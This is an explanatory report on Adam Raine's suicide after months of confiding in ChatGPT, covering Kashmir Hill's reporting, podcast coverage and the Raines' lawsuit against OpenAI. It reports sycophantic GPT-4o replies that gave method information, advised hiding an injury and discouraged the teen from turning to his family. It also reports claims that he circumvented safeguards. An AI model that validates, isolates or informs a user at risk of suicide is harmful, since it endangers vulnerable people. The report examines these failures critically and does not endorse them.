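# Kashmir Hill on Hard Fork: Adam Raine's Death, ChatGPT and the Lawsuit Against OpenAI

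## Hill's reporting and the Hard Fork episode

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had confided for months in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and his family learned of this only after his death, when his father went through his phone. On 26 August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The same day, The New York Times published Kashmir Hill's report on the story, *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025). Anyone in the United States who is having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

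Hill is a feature writer on the business desk of The New York Times, where she covers technology and privacy. By the time she met the Raines, she had spent much of the year writing about people whose relationships with chatbots had become strange. One woman had fallen in love with ChatGPT. Others had become convinced, over very long conversations, that they were mathematical geniuses or were living in a simulation.

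The New York Times' weekly technology podcast, *Hard Fork*, also covered the case. Its hosts at the time were Kevin Roose, a Times columnist, and Casey Newton, who founded the technology publication Platformer. The show began in 2022 and turned towards AI as the industry boomed, according to *Roose, Newton sign with talent agency* (Roush, 2026). Roose has since left the paper, and in September 2026 NPR announced a new show with both men, *Machine Gods* (NPR, 2026). *Hard Fork*'s episode notes from August to December 2025 do not list Hill as a guest. The hosts discussed the case without her for a few minutes on their 19 September show. She gave her own spoken account on a different podcast, *Decoder*.

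### GPT-4o and sycophancy

When Adam used ChatGPT, it ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Like other chatbot models, GPT-4o composes each reply from the patterns it learned in training and the text of the conversation so far. On Decoder, in The Verge's *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025), Hill described a feedback loop between user and chatbot. Someone who keeps returning to dark thoughts may get replies that drift the same way, and those replies shape what the person writes next.

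Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when that does harm, makes the loop worse. It comes partly from training models to produce the kinds of replies that people rate highly, since people like praise and agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because users found it too flattering, and the habit became well enough known to be nicknamed "glazing", as Olson (2025) recalled in *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers*.

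Hill told The Verge that GPT-4o was sycophantic even without the withdrawn update, and that this model linked all the cases she had written about. The ordinary version is the relevant one in Adam's case because he had begun confiding in ChatGPT the previous November. However, her evidence is a series of individual cases that came to her because something had gone wrong. They can show a pattern of failure but not how often it happens.

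### What the article reported

Adam's friends knew him as a prankster, so some of them did not at first believe he had died. His high school had removed him from the basketball team for disciplinary reasons in his freshman year, and in the autumn of 2024 a long-standing illness flared up badly enough that he switched to an online programme and finished his sophomore year at home. He began staying up late and sleeping into the day. Around then he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that the lawsuit dates the exchanges from September 2024, which agrees with Hill's chronology. In January he signed up for a paid account.

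Much in Adam's life seemed to be going well. He went to the gym with his brother almost every night, his grades had improved, and he was looking forward to going back to school. His family noticed that he was withdrawn and more serious in his last month, but they did not connect this with ChatGPT, which his father thought of as a study aid.

Matthew Raine, a hotel executive, opened Adam's phone expecting to find an explanation in his text messages or social media. In the ChatGPT app's list of past conversations, he saw a title that made him start reading, and he read for hours. When his wife, Maria, a social worker and therapist, came in to check on him, he told her that Adam had been best friends with ChatGPT. She read the same conversations and concluded that "ChatGPT killed my son."

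Adam had been using ChatGPT for homework, but at the end of November 2024 he began confiding in it, writing that he felt emotionally numb and saw no meaning in life. By Hill's account, the early replies were about what one would hope for, offering sympathy and steering him towards the things that did feel meaningful to him. Later, too, ChatGPT repeatedly recommended that he tell someone how he felt, and it often displayed crisis hotline numbers and advice to seek help. He also talked with it about politics, girls, family troubles and the novels he was reading, and Hill found its literary commentary eloquent.

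Hill writes that in January Adam asked ChatGPT about methods of suicide and it supplied information. He made several attempts from March onwards. After one of them he asked whether other people would notice an injury, and ChatGPT's reply included advice on hiding it. He wrote afterwards that he had tried to get his mother to see the injury and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT said that such a moment could seem to confirm his worst fears, and assured him that he was not invisible to it. At the end of March he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to leave it, and presented the chat as the first place where anyone would really see him.

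That last exchange is probably the most damaging in the article. A boy was describing a way of getting his family to intervene, and ChatGPT talked him out of it in intimate language. The exchange is also hard to blame on a missing hotline number, since ChatGPT had already shown him many.

### How much Hill could see for herself

Hill did not have the full log because the Raines declined to share it with the Times. The messages she quotes appear in the complaint that opened the lawsuit. Her descriptions of the log as a whole, including how often the crisis messages came up, rely on Matthew Raine's reading of it. Her first-hand reporting consisted of the family's account, which they gave her in interviews, and the views of outside experts and a member of OpenAI's safety team.

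Lawyers chose the quotations in the complaint to support their claim. If the complaint reproduces them accurately, ChatGPT gave those replies to a teenager in danger, which is serious whatever the rest of the log contains. But the quotations don't show how typical those replies were over months of use, or what came just before and after each one.

Hill wrote that why Adam took his life, or what might have prevented it, "is impossible to know with certainty". She considered his hours with the chatbot alongside his medication, his isolation, his reading and the ordinary pressures on a teenage boy. Jonathan Singer, a suicide-prevention expert at Loyola University Chicago, told her that people have many reasons for thinking about ending their lives and that "it's rarely one thing". Adam's family is far more definite about the cause. In his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Examining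 the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Matthew Raine (2025) accused ChatGPT of spending months coaching his son towards suicide. He and his wife believe that without ChatGPT Adam would still be alive, though in distress and in need of help.

### Empathy and help

Much of the article is about a design decision that OpenAI made well before the lawsuit. The safety-team member told Hill that the company had thought an earlier version of the chatbot wasn't sophisticated enough to discuss self-harm responsibly. When that version detected language about suicide, it gave a hotline number and would not otherwise engage. Experts then advised OpenAI that continued dialogue might support people better. Users also found the cut-off jarring because they had been treating the chatbot as a diary. OpenAI settled on what the employee called a middle ground, in which the chatbot shares crisis resources and keeps talking.

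A reasonable argument for that choice is that a person who has just admitted to something painful and gets a canned refusal may well not try again. But a counsellor who keeps talking can also act on what they hear. Shelby Rowe, who directs the Suicide Prevention Resource Center at the University of Oklahoma, thought a chatbot differed from a counsellor in this respect. "You're going to get empathy," she told Hill, "but you're not going to get help." Crisis workers learn to recognise when a person needs an intervention or a welfare check, while a chatbot lacks that judgement and cannot act in the physical world.

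Bradley Stein, a child psychiatrist who had co-written a study of how chatbots judge responses to suicidal thoughts, was more positive about the technology. He thought it could be an incredible resource for children working through their problems. But he agreed with the other expert that chatbots fail to pass conversations on to somebody with more expertise, and called them "really stupid" at recognising when to do so.

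Maria Raine made the same complaint as a parent, saying that nothing alerted her that her son's life was in danger. Some experts wanted companies to have human moderators review conversations that suggest distress, which would mean strangers reading what users regard as private. When Hill asked OpenAI when a person might look at a chat, a spokeswoman pointed her to a help page. According to that page, staff might read a chat if the user asked them to, if a legal matter called for it, or if they were looking into misuse or a security problem. They could also use chats to improve the model, unless the user had opted out. The page did not list danger to the user as a reason.

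OpenAI conceded part of the problem in its statement to Hill. It wrote that its safeguards, the training and automatic checks meant to stop harmful replies, work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. Adam's exchanges with ChatGPT were very long.

Hill also looked for evidence beyond Adam's case and found little. Annika Schoene, an AI safety researcher at Northeastern University, had tested how easily five chatbots would give advice on suicide and self-harm. Only Inflection AI's Pi and the free version of ChatGPT fully passed, repeatedly declining and referring her to a helpline. The paid version of ChatGPT gave harmful information. Adam became a paying user in January, so the result may be relevant to his case, but one researcher's test cannot explain why the two versions behaved differently. Schoene sent her findings to OpenAI and other companies in May 2025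 and heard nothing back.

Research on chatbots and mental health is mixed. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, respondents reported largely positive effects, and some said they no longer had suicidal thoughts. But the survey included only people who had chosen to use the product. A randomised trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness and less socialising, though this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Neither study provides much evidence about teenagers in acute crisis.

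### The case on Hard Fork

The hosts of Hard Fork had already covered related subjects. In spring 2025, they devoted part of The New York Times' *The Dangers of A.I. Flattery + Kevin Meets the Orb + Group Chat Chat* to the over-flattering ChatGPT update. On 15 August, eleven days before Hill's article, they discussed users upset at losing the older ChatGPT when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, and what the outcry indicated about people's emotional ties to chatbots.

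The first show after the article, on 29 August, covered the American government's stake in the chip maker Intel and the Trump family's technology projects, and included an interview with a head of the driverless-car company Waymo. Adam's case came up three weeks later, in Hard Fork's *Charlie Kirk and Online Rage + Inside Trump’s Chip Flip* (2025), as one item in a closing round-up of AI news. The item ran for under four minutes, according to a published summary. It covered OpenAI's plan to estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18, give them a restricted version, and possibly involve law enforcement in extreme cases. The hosts connected the plan with the Raines' lawsuit and with the Senate hearing at which Matthew Raine had testified that week. Hard Fork listed Hill's article as further reading. Neither the show notes nor the summary records a disagreement between Roose and Newton, or a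 view from either on who was responsible for Adam's death.

Hard Fork's hosts had spent far more time on an earlier death. In October 2024, the journalist Laurie Segall joined them on *The Elon-ction + Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen’s Suicide?* (2024) to talk about Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk with role-playing characters. The episode's introduction included the question of what Silicon Valley should do to make its apps safer for children. Sewell's mother sued the company, and in May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss her case. The Tech Justice Law Project, which had helped bring her suit, later filed the Raines' suit together with the law firm Edelson.

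Character.AI offers invented personalities, and much of their appeal is the attachment users form to them, whereas Adam went to ChatGPT for help with schoolwork. The Center for Humane Technology (2025), an advocacy group, drew this contrast between a companion bot and a general-purpose chatbot on its own podcast. Parents who had followed the Setzer case could reasonably have kept their children away from companion apps without worrying about ChatGPT, which by OpenAI's count had 700 million weekly users when Hill's article appeared. Character.AI later decided to bar under-18s from its chatbots, which Roose and Newton discussed on 31 October 2025. A similar ban is harder to apply to ChatGPT because teenagers use it for homework.

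### Hill's own account

In September 2025 Hill appeared on The Daily, the Times's news podcast. The episode notes describe a general discussion of how chatbots can distort a user's sense of reality. She was more specific about Adam on the 18 September episode of Decoder, which Hayden Field, The Verge's senior AI reporter, guest-hosted.

Hill was most struck in her reporting that everyone around Adam told her the same thing. They had seen him become more serious and start talking about politics and philosophy, but none of them knew that his conversations with ChatGPT were part of the change. In March and April he used it for many hours a day. Field remarked that parents have learned to look at a child's texts or Snapchat messages but don't think to check a chatbot's history.

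Field asked how a depressed person confiding in a chatbot differs from someone whose delusions a chatbot feeds. Hill thought the mechanism was much the same, since in both cases the chatbot follows the user's lead. An expert she had interviewed compared the chatbot to a sycophantic improv actor who fits into whatever scene the user sets up. But users often do not know they are in a scene, and they take the replies for an authoritative source, even an oracle.

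The comparison fits the delusion cases better than Adam's. People who believed they had made a great discovery were mistaken, and the chatbot reinforced their belief. Nothing in the published excerpts suggests that Adam misunderstood what he was talking to. If the complaint is right, he was harmed by the information he received and by replies that drew him away from his family, and a chatbot could cause either harm without deceiving the user.

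Field asked whether Hill believed AI companies when they said they were surprised by how attached people had become. "So if they are surprised, it surprises me," Hill said. Some of the people she had interviewed were on ChatGPT for eight hours a day. She thought a company would notice that if it were looking, and said that perhaps the companies were not. She faulted them for doing too little research on how people are affected by interacting with something that talks so much like a human being. Her charge of neglect is milder than the allegation in the Raines' lawsuit that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependency.

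## The parents' case against OpenAI

Lawyers for Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. In Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025), the parents call Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They argue that OpenAI built GPT-4o to make users emotionally dependent and released it after a rushed safety review. They also argue that the company's software detected the danger Adam was in and that nobody acted.

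The case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, number CGC-25-628528. The defendants are three OpenAI companies and Altman, as well as ten employees and ten investors whose names the lawyers did not yet know. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Other plaintiffs have since brought similar suits, and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) concerns a petition to coordinate them with the Raines' case.

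### The seven claims

The Raines are suing for their own loss and on Adam's behalf, for claims he could have brought himself. Their lawyers amended the complaint in October 2025 but kept the same seven claims.

| Claim | What the Raines must show | What they seek |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability: design defect | GPT-4o was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its dangers outweighed its benefits | Damages for Adam's suffering and financial losses before he died; punitive damages |
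| Strict liability: failure to warn | OpenAI knew or could have known of dangers that ordinary users would not expect, and did not warn them adequately | The same |
| Negligence: design defect | A reasonably careful company would have designed GPT-4o differently | The same |
| Negligence: failure to warn | A reasonably careful company would have warned users and their families | The same |
| Unfair competition | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and Adam lost money through them | A refund of his subscription; court orders |
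| Wrongful death | The defendants' wrongful acts or neglect caused Adam's death | Damages for his parents' loss of his company and support, and for funeral costs |
| Survival action | Adam would have had the product, negligence and unfair-competition claims if he had lived | Damages for his suffering and financial losses; punitive damages |

Under strict liability, a manufacturer is responsible for the harm a defective product does even if it took reasonable care. The Raines could therefore win on this claim without proving what anyone at OpenAI knew or intended. But strict liability applies to products, and it is debatable whether a chatbot counts as one. Edelson PC asserts that it does, and elsewhere calls GPT-4o "product-like software". The negligence claims depend less on that label, but they require proof of carelessness.

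The Raines also have to connect OpenAI's conduct with Adam's death. Their product and negligence claims allege that the defects and missing warnings were a "substantial factor" in his death, which is a lower bar than being the only cause. Jonathan Singer told Hill that suicide rarely has one cause, but the family could still win, because a jury could find that illness, isolation and ChatGPT all contributed.

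The unfair-competition claim is the most unusual. It relies on a Californian criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, and on the rules on who may practise psychotherapy. Edelson PC argue that a person who wrote what ChatGPT wrote would face prosecution. The comparison is powerful, but the criminal law requires a deliberate act, and it is far from clear who would be acting deliberately when a chatbot replies. The refund would cover only a few months of a subscription, so the claim matters more because it gives the court a basis for ordering changes to ChatGPT.

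Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, dated 22 October 2025, lists the court orders the family wants. OpenAI would have to verify users' ages, obtain parental consent for minors, and tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT would have to refuse every request about suicide methods and automatically end any conversation in which those methods or self-harm came up. An independent monitor would audit the company each quarter. In the body of the complaint, the lawyers also ask that OpenAI delete models built from conversations with Adam and other minors where it lacked proper safeguards. They request a jury trial and leave the amount of damages to be determined there.

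Ending the conversation is the most debatable of these demands, because OpenAI had dropped its earlier cut-off on expert advice. The lawyers cite a September 2025 open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by stating that it is not human and directing the user to someone they trust or to 988. A chatbot could do that without ending the conversation.

### Dependence and isolation

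The factual argument starts with how GPT-4o worked. Its memory feature saved personal details and used them in later conversations. OpenAI turned this feature on by default, and Adam left it on. The model wrote in the first person, expressed sympathy, and often ended a reply by offering to keep talking. Edelson PC argue that these features, together with sycophancy and constant availability, made ChatGPT a confidant that no human could compete with, and that teenagers were especially likely to be drawn in.

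The parents can more easily show that the features had this effect on Adam than that OpenAI intended it, because memory and a friendly tone are also useful to someone revising for a chemistry test. The lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but this is weak evidence about the version Adam used. The company was describing the withdrawn update, which came out about two weeks after he died.

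The parents next argue that ChatGPT's replies came between Adam and his family. Besides the exchanges in Hill's article, Edelson PC quote a conversation in which Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas it had seen everything. In late March, after Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. It then offered to help him work out who might be safest to talk to, or to keep the matter between the two of them.

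These replies are the best evidence for the claim that ChatGPT isolated Adam because they concern particular people who could have helped him. Some of the complaint's broader statements go too far. The lawyers write that ChatGPT never redirected Adam elsewhere, but a few pages later they describe it giving him crisis resources and suggesting that he reach out for help. Their better argument is that these suggestions achieved little because ChatGPT then continued the conversation. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that it went on to supply information about methods, including the one Adam used.

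### The flagged messages

The Raines also argue that OpenAI could see what was happening. Its moderation software scores each message on how likely it is to contain self-harm or other harmful material. According to Edelson PC, the software flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory also recorded that he was 16. No one contacted his parents, and no automatic system ended a conversation.

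The complaint does not explain how the family's lawyers got scores from OpenAI's systems before the company had to hand over evidence. They may have run Adam's chat log through the moderation tool themselves, since OpenAI makes it available to outside developers. If so, the scores show what the software could detect. They wouldn't prove that OpenAI had the same results while Adam was alive, or that an employee ever saw them, which matters a great deal for the allegation that the company knew.

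The flags are limited evidence even of what OpenAI could have detected. More than half of them scored 50 per cent or lower, and the lawyers don't say how many ordinary conversations the software would flag at the same level. They cite OpenAI's claim of up to 99.8 per cent accuracy in detecting self-harm content, but they also report that the last photograph Adam sent, hours before his death, scored zero. A system that relied on single scores would have missed this message, the most urgent one. It would have done better by tracking the pattern over several months, which the lawyers say OpenAI's technology could do.

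In the count that newspapers and the family have repeated most, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The subject came up constantly, but only the messages themselves can show whether ChatGPT encouraged or discouraged him. ChatGPT may have pressed the subject on him in places, but chatbots also write at greater length than teenagers do, and a message recommending a suicide hotline adds to the total.

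Edelson PC compares this with copyright, where ChatGPT reliably refuses to reproduce a whole book. The comparison supports the claim that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse requests about suicide methods more consistently. It supports automatic cut-offs less well, because when Adam asked for a picture of a public figure, ChatGPT declined and then offered to help with something else instead of ending the conversation.

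### The testing of GPT-4o

The Raines blame the weak safeguards partly on haste. They say OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its Gemini model on 14 May. They allege that the company then squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Edelson PC draws on press reports and public remarks by people who worked at OpenAI, including one who said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

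A rushed review would be evidence of carelessness, but it would not by itself show that more time would have saved Adam. The team that called the process "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks, and studying those risks for longer might not have revealed how GPT-4o would behave with a depressed teenager over several months.

OpenAI's own test results are more relevant. In the report it published with GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-4o got a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests. In tests with several rounds of conversation, its score fell to 73.5 per cent. Edelson PC infer that OpenAI had checked GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before releasing a product designed for long exchanges. The two tests may have differed in difficulty as well as length, so longer conversations may not explain the whole gap. Still, a failure rate above a quarter is high,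 and OpenAI could have run the longer test in 2024.

### Matthew Raine before the Senate

On 16 September 2025, three weeks after the family sued, Matthew Raine testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, also appeared. Raine told senators that on the day Adam died, Altman had used a public talk to defend releasing AI systems and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". He wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or take GPT-4o off the market.

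His testimony relies on the same chat log as the lawsuit and repeats its counts, so it is not independent evidence for them. But he could say firsthand that the family had worried about the familiar dangers of the internet and not about ChatGPT, which bears directly on the claim that OpenAI should have warned families.

### The amended complaint and the Model Spec

The October amendment shifted the focus of the case from rushed testing to OpenAI's written rules. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reported that the family's lawyers described this as a change from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. The family would have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. But the August complaint had already accused the company of malice and "conscious disregard" for young users,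 so the amendment mainly added new facts to support that accusation.

Those facts concern the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave, and the guidelines that came before it. Edelson PC allege that OpenAI weakened the rules on self-harm twice:

- **July 2022 to May 2024:** ChatGPT had to refuse outright to discuss suicide or self-harm.
- **8 May 2024:** Five days before GPT-4o's launch, the first Model Spec replaced refusal with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation".
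- **12 February 2025:** Two months before Adam's death, a revision took self-harm off the list of disallowed content and merely urged care in risky situations.

The documents support parts of this. The 2022 guidelines called for refusing content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower than any mention of suicidal feelings. But the old chatbot may have been as strict in practice as the lawyers say, judging by what the OpenAI employee told Hill.

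The May 2024 Model Spec does instruct the model to stay in the conversation, but the lawyers' quotation stops just before a sentence that refers to a separate rule against enabling or encouraging self-harm. The lawyers acknowledge that rule elsewhere but treat it as secondary. The document's structure suggests that the rule took priority, since the instruction to keep talking was among the defaults and the ban was among the rules. The lawyers also argue that the spec barred the model from asking users what they meant, but OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists asking clarifying questions, when necessary, among the defaults.

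The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is clearer still. It states that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm" and gives this rule the highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers can override it. The advice on supporting people in distress, including the instruction never to quit the conversation, has less authority. One sample answer refuses information about methods, gives crisis resources, and then offers to keep listening. Self-harm is indeed missing from the list of disallowed content, but Ostrovsky describes that list as new in February, so it is doubtful that self-harm was "removed" from it. *News Alert* (2025), an unsigned summary that takes the family's side, goes further than the complaint and claims that OpenAI downgraded the ban to an instruction to take care, which the text of the ban contradicts.

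Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told Ostrovsky that the rules contradicted each other and that giving a computer contradictory rules causes problems. The sample answer shows that a model can follow both rules in a single reply. His point is more persuasive for a conversation that lasts months, where a model that must always stay and sympathise has many more chances to make a mistake. But the written rules prohibited the worst replies in the complaint, which weakens the allegation that ChatGPT was working exactly as OpenAI designed it. The Raines can still make the simpler argument that OpenAI sold a product that did not reliably follow the company's most basic rule about suicide.

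The Raines' lawyers believe the real motive for the February revision was to keep people using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented the revision as a commitment to intellectual freedom, meaning that people should be able to explore difficult subjects without arbitrary restrictions. The published rules don't settle this, and internal messages from the time would be much better evidence.

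### Adam's rising use

The lawyers point to Adam's use of ChatGPT to connect him with the February revision. According to *News Alert*, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to 200 in March and 300 in April. The share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 per cent to 11 and then 17 per cent. Edelson PC write that his use "skyrocketed" after the change.

The increase is alarming, but its timing is poor evidence that the revision caused it. There is no figure for February, so it is unclear whether the rise began before or after the change. His condition was also getting worse, which could have led him to write more whatever the rules were. The family itself says ChatGPT was already giving him information about methods in January, before the revision. ChatGPT also may not have changed on the date the document gives, since OpenAI noted in the February text that its models did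 "not yet fully reflect" the rules.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with the number of flagged messages. Seventeen per cent of 300 chats a day is about 50, but the complaint reports somewhat more than 20 flagged messages a week in April. The two counts may measure different things, such as keywords and moderation scores, but the lawyers do not define either.

The claim of intentional misconduct depends more on what OpenAI knew than on how Adam's use changed. Edelson PC rely on OpenAI's admission about long conversations, because the company wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time". The admission gives no date for that discovery, and the lawyers acknowledge that it might have come during testing or in the months after the launch. They also allege, "on information and belief", that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises among users after May 2024. Lawyers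 use that phrase for something a party believes to be true but cannot yet prove from its own knowledge.

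## OpenAI's defence and the points in dispute

OpenAI filed its answer to the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy, denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and argued that a full reading of his chat history would show this. An answer, in which a defendant responds to the allegations and lists its defences, is argument rather than evidence, and lawyers tend to include every defence they might need later.

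OpenAI explained its position the same day in a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). It expressed sympathy for the family but complained that the lawsuit quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats. It said its response to the lawsuit included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal.

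### The answer and the family's replies

OpenAI's strongest point is its claim, reported by Bloomberg Law, that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times.

The family's lawyers reply that the rest of the conversation undid this advice. J. Eli Wade-Scott, who represents the Raines, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". Fortune (2025), summarizing the complaint, reported that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. Both sides' figures could be correct. The lawyers count 377 messages flagged for self-harm, so if ChatGPT made only slightly more than 100 referrals, most of those messages probably did not get one.

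OpenAI also relies on Adam's history. According to the filing, he told ChatGPT that he had shown "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm", including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it. Wade-Scott said it was disingenuous for the company to shift liability and that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to before he died. That does not rebut the history, but the family doesn't need to, because they can accept that Adam was already at risk and argue that ChatGPT made the danger worse.

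OpenAI also says that Adam reported getting detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI platform. It alleges that he got past ChatGPT's warnings. Wade-Scott responds by pointing to what ChatGPT itself told Adam, including in their final conversation.

The most painful part of OpenAI's answer for the family is its account of Adam's last weeks, which says he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people he trusted for help and that they had ignored him. The family's lawyers blame ChatGPT for much of this isolation. OpenAI's evidence is also Adam's own description, which he gave to a chatbot when he was in despair. For example, when he hoped his mother would notice an injury, she may not have seen it.

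OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use. Jay Edelson replied that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to work, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. He called the filing "disturbing" and said it ignored the family's evidence about GPT-4o's rushed release and the changes to the Model Spec.

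### Whether ChatGPT contributed to the death

The Raines have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death. Under California law, conduct usually fails this test if the same harm would have happened without it. The jury would therefore have to decide what Adam would probably have done if ChatGPT had behaved differently. It would not need to be certain, which Hill thought was impossible.

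His use of other sources matters most here. If he already had the same information from a website or another chatbot, OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT's answers about methods changed nothing. That argument is much weaker for the replies that discouraged him from turning to his family, because a website would not have had details about his brother and mother or told him how to deal with them. The isolation claim is therefore probably the family's better route to proving causation.

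A defendant generally cannot escape liability because the injured person was already vulnerable, so Adam's earlier risk would not excuse conduct that made his death more likely. However, courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide, because they treated it as a separate act that broke the causal link to the defendant's conduct. They have made exceptions, notably where the defendant had a duty to protect the person who died.

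OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users, or more than a million people, have conversations that suggest suicidal thinking or planning. In a group that large, some people would die by suicide whether or not ChatGPT did anything wrong, so proving that the chatbot contributed to a death takes evidence from the conversations themselves, not just a history of long use.

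The most helpful evidence would be the complete transcripts, Adam's medical records and any log from the other AI platform. A jury could then see whether his condition changed after particular replies, and whether what he told ChatGPT about his past was accurate. On 17 December 2025 OpenAI updated its statement to say that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts under seal. It said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

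In a later case, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026 after using ChatGPT, is suing OpenAI. The father's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If they can prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to blame circumstances that existed before he used the chatbot. It could still argue that families and investigators often miss a teenager's distress, as Adam's family did.

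### What OpenAI could foresee

In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI blames "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to NBC's reporting, which LexisNexis quoted. "Unforeseeable" is the hardest of these words to defend. OpenAI had already taken experts' advice and changed how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users, so it had foreseen that some users would be suicidal.

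OpenAI could argue more narrowly that it expected such conversations but did not foresee how its safeguards would fail over several months. Its later admission that safeguards weaken in long chats gives this some support. The company's logs could show whether its systems flagged Adam's messages while he was alive, and whether any employee saw the results.

Two of OpenAI's defences are also in tension. The company relies on what Adam told ChatGPT to show that he was at risk before he used it. But the more clearly he described a history of suicidal thoughts, the more information ChatGPT had about the danger he was in. OpenAI could reply that its staff do not know something just because a user typed it in a conversation. The court may have to decide whether this matters when the company designs software to detect such messages.

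In November 2025, Hill and her colleague Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the Times on what OpenAI knew about versions of ChatGPT that validated users too readily. In March 2025, the month before Adam died, Altman and other executives received a series of emails from people describing extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. In April, the company tested the update it later withdrew and found that people were more likely to return to it each day. Staff who checked the model's manner thought something was off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

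The March emails are more useful evidence for the Raines because they arrived while Adam was alive. They suggest that executives had some warning of how intensely people were responding to the chatbot, but not that they were warned a teenager might be at risk of suicide. OpenAI decided to release the April update after his death, so that decision supports only the family's broader claim that the company put frequent use ahead of caution.

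OpenAI has also relied on foreseeability in cases about violence. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Families of victims of a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by contrast, allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that the company failed to report her, according to Michigan Public (2026).

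Those cases concern harm to strangers, and American courts usually hesitate to hold a company responsible for someone else's crime. Adam, however, was OpenAI's customer, and the Raines complain about what ChatGPT told him as well as what the company failed to report. A win for OpenAI in the Florida case would therefore not necessarily help it against the Raines.

### Product, service or protected speech

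OpenAI has argued in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families answer that its makers chose to favour emotional intimacy over safety, and that such a design choice can be a defect. If OpenAI wins this point, the Raines would lose their strict-liability claims but could still pursue negligence.

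The label does not settle whether the law protects ChatGPT's replies as speech. In 1991 a federal appeals court considered a guide to wild mushrooms after readers who relied on it became seriously ill. The judges held that the ideas in a book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. They contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. Adam used ChatGPT both to discuss fiction, where it resembles the book, and for instructions he relied on, where it resembles the chart.

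The closest ruling on chatbots is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over Sewell Setzer's death. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' replies. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the replies were speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, but not those about the ideas its characters expressed.

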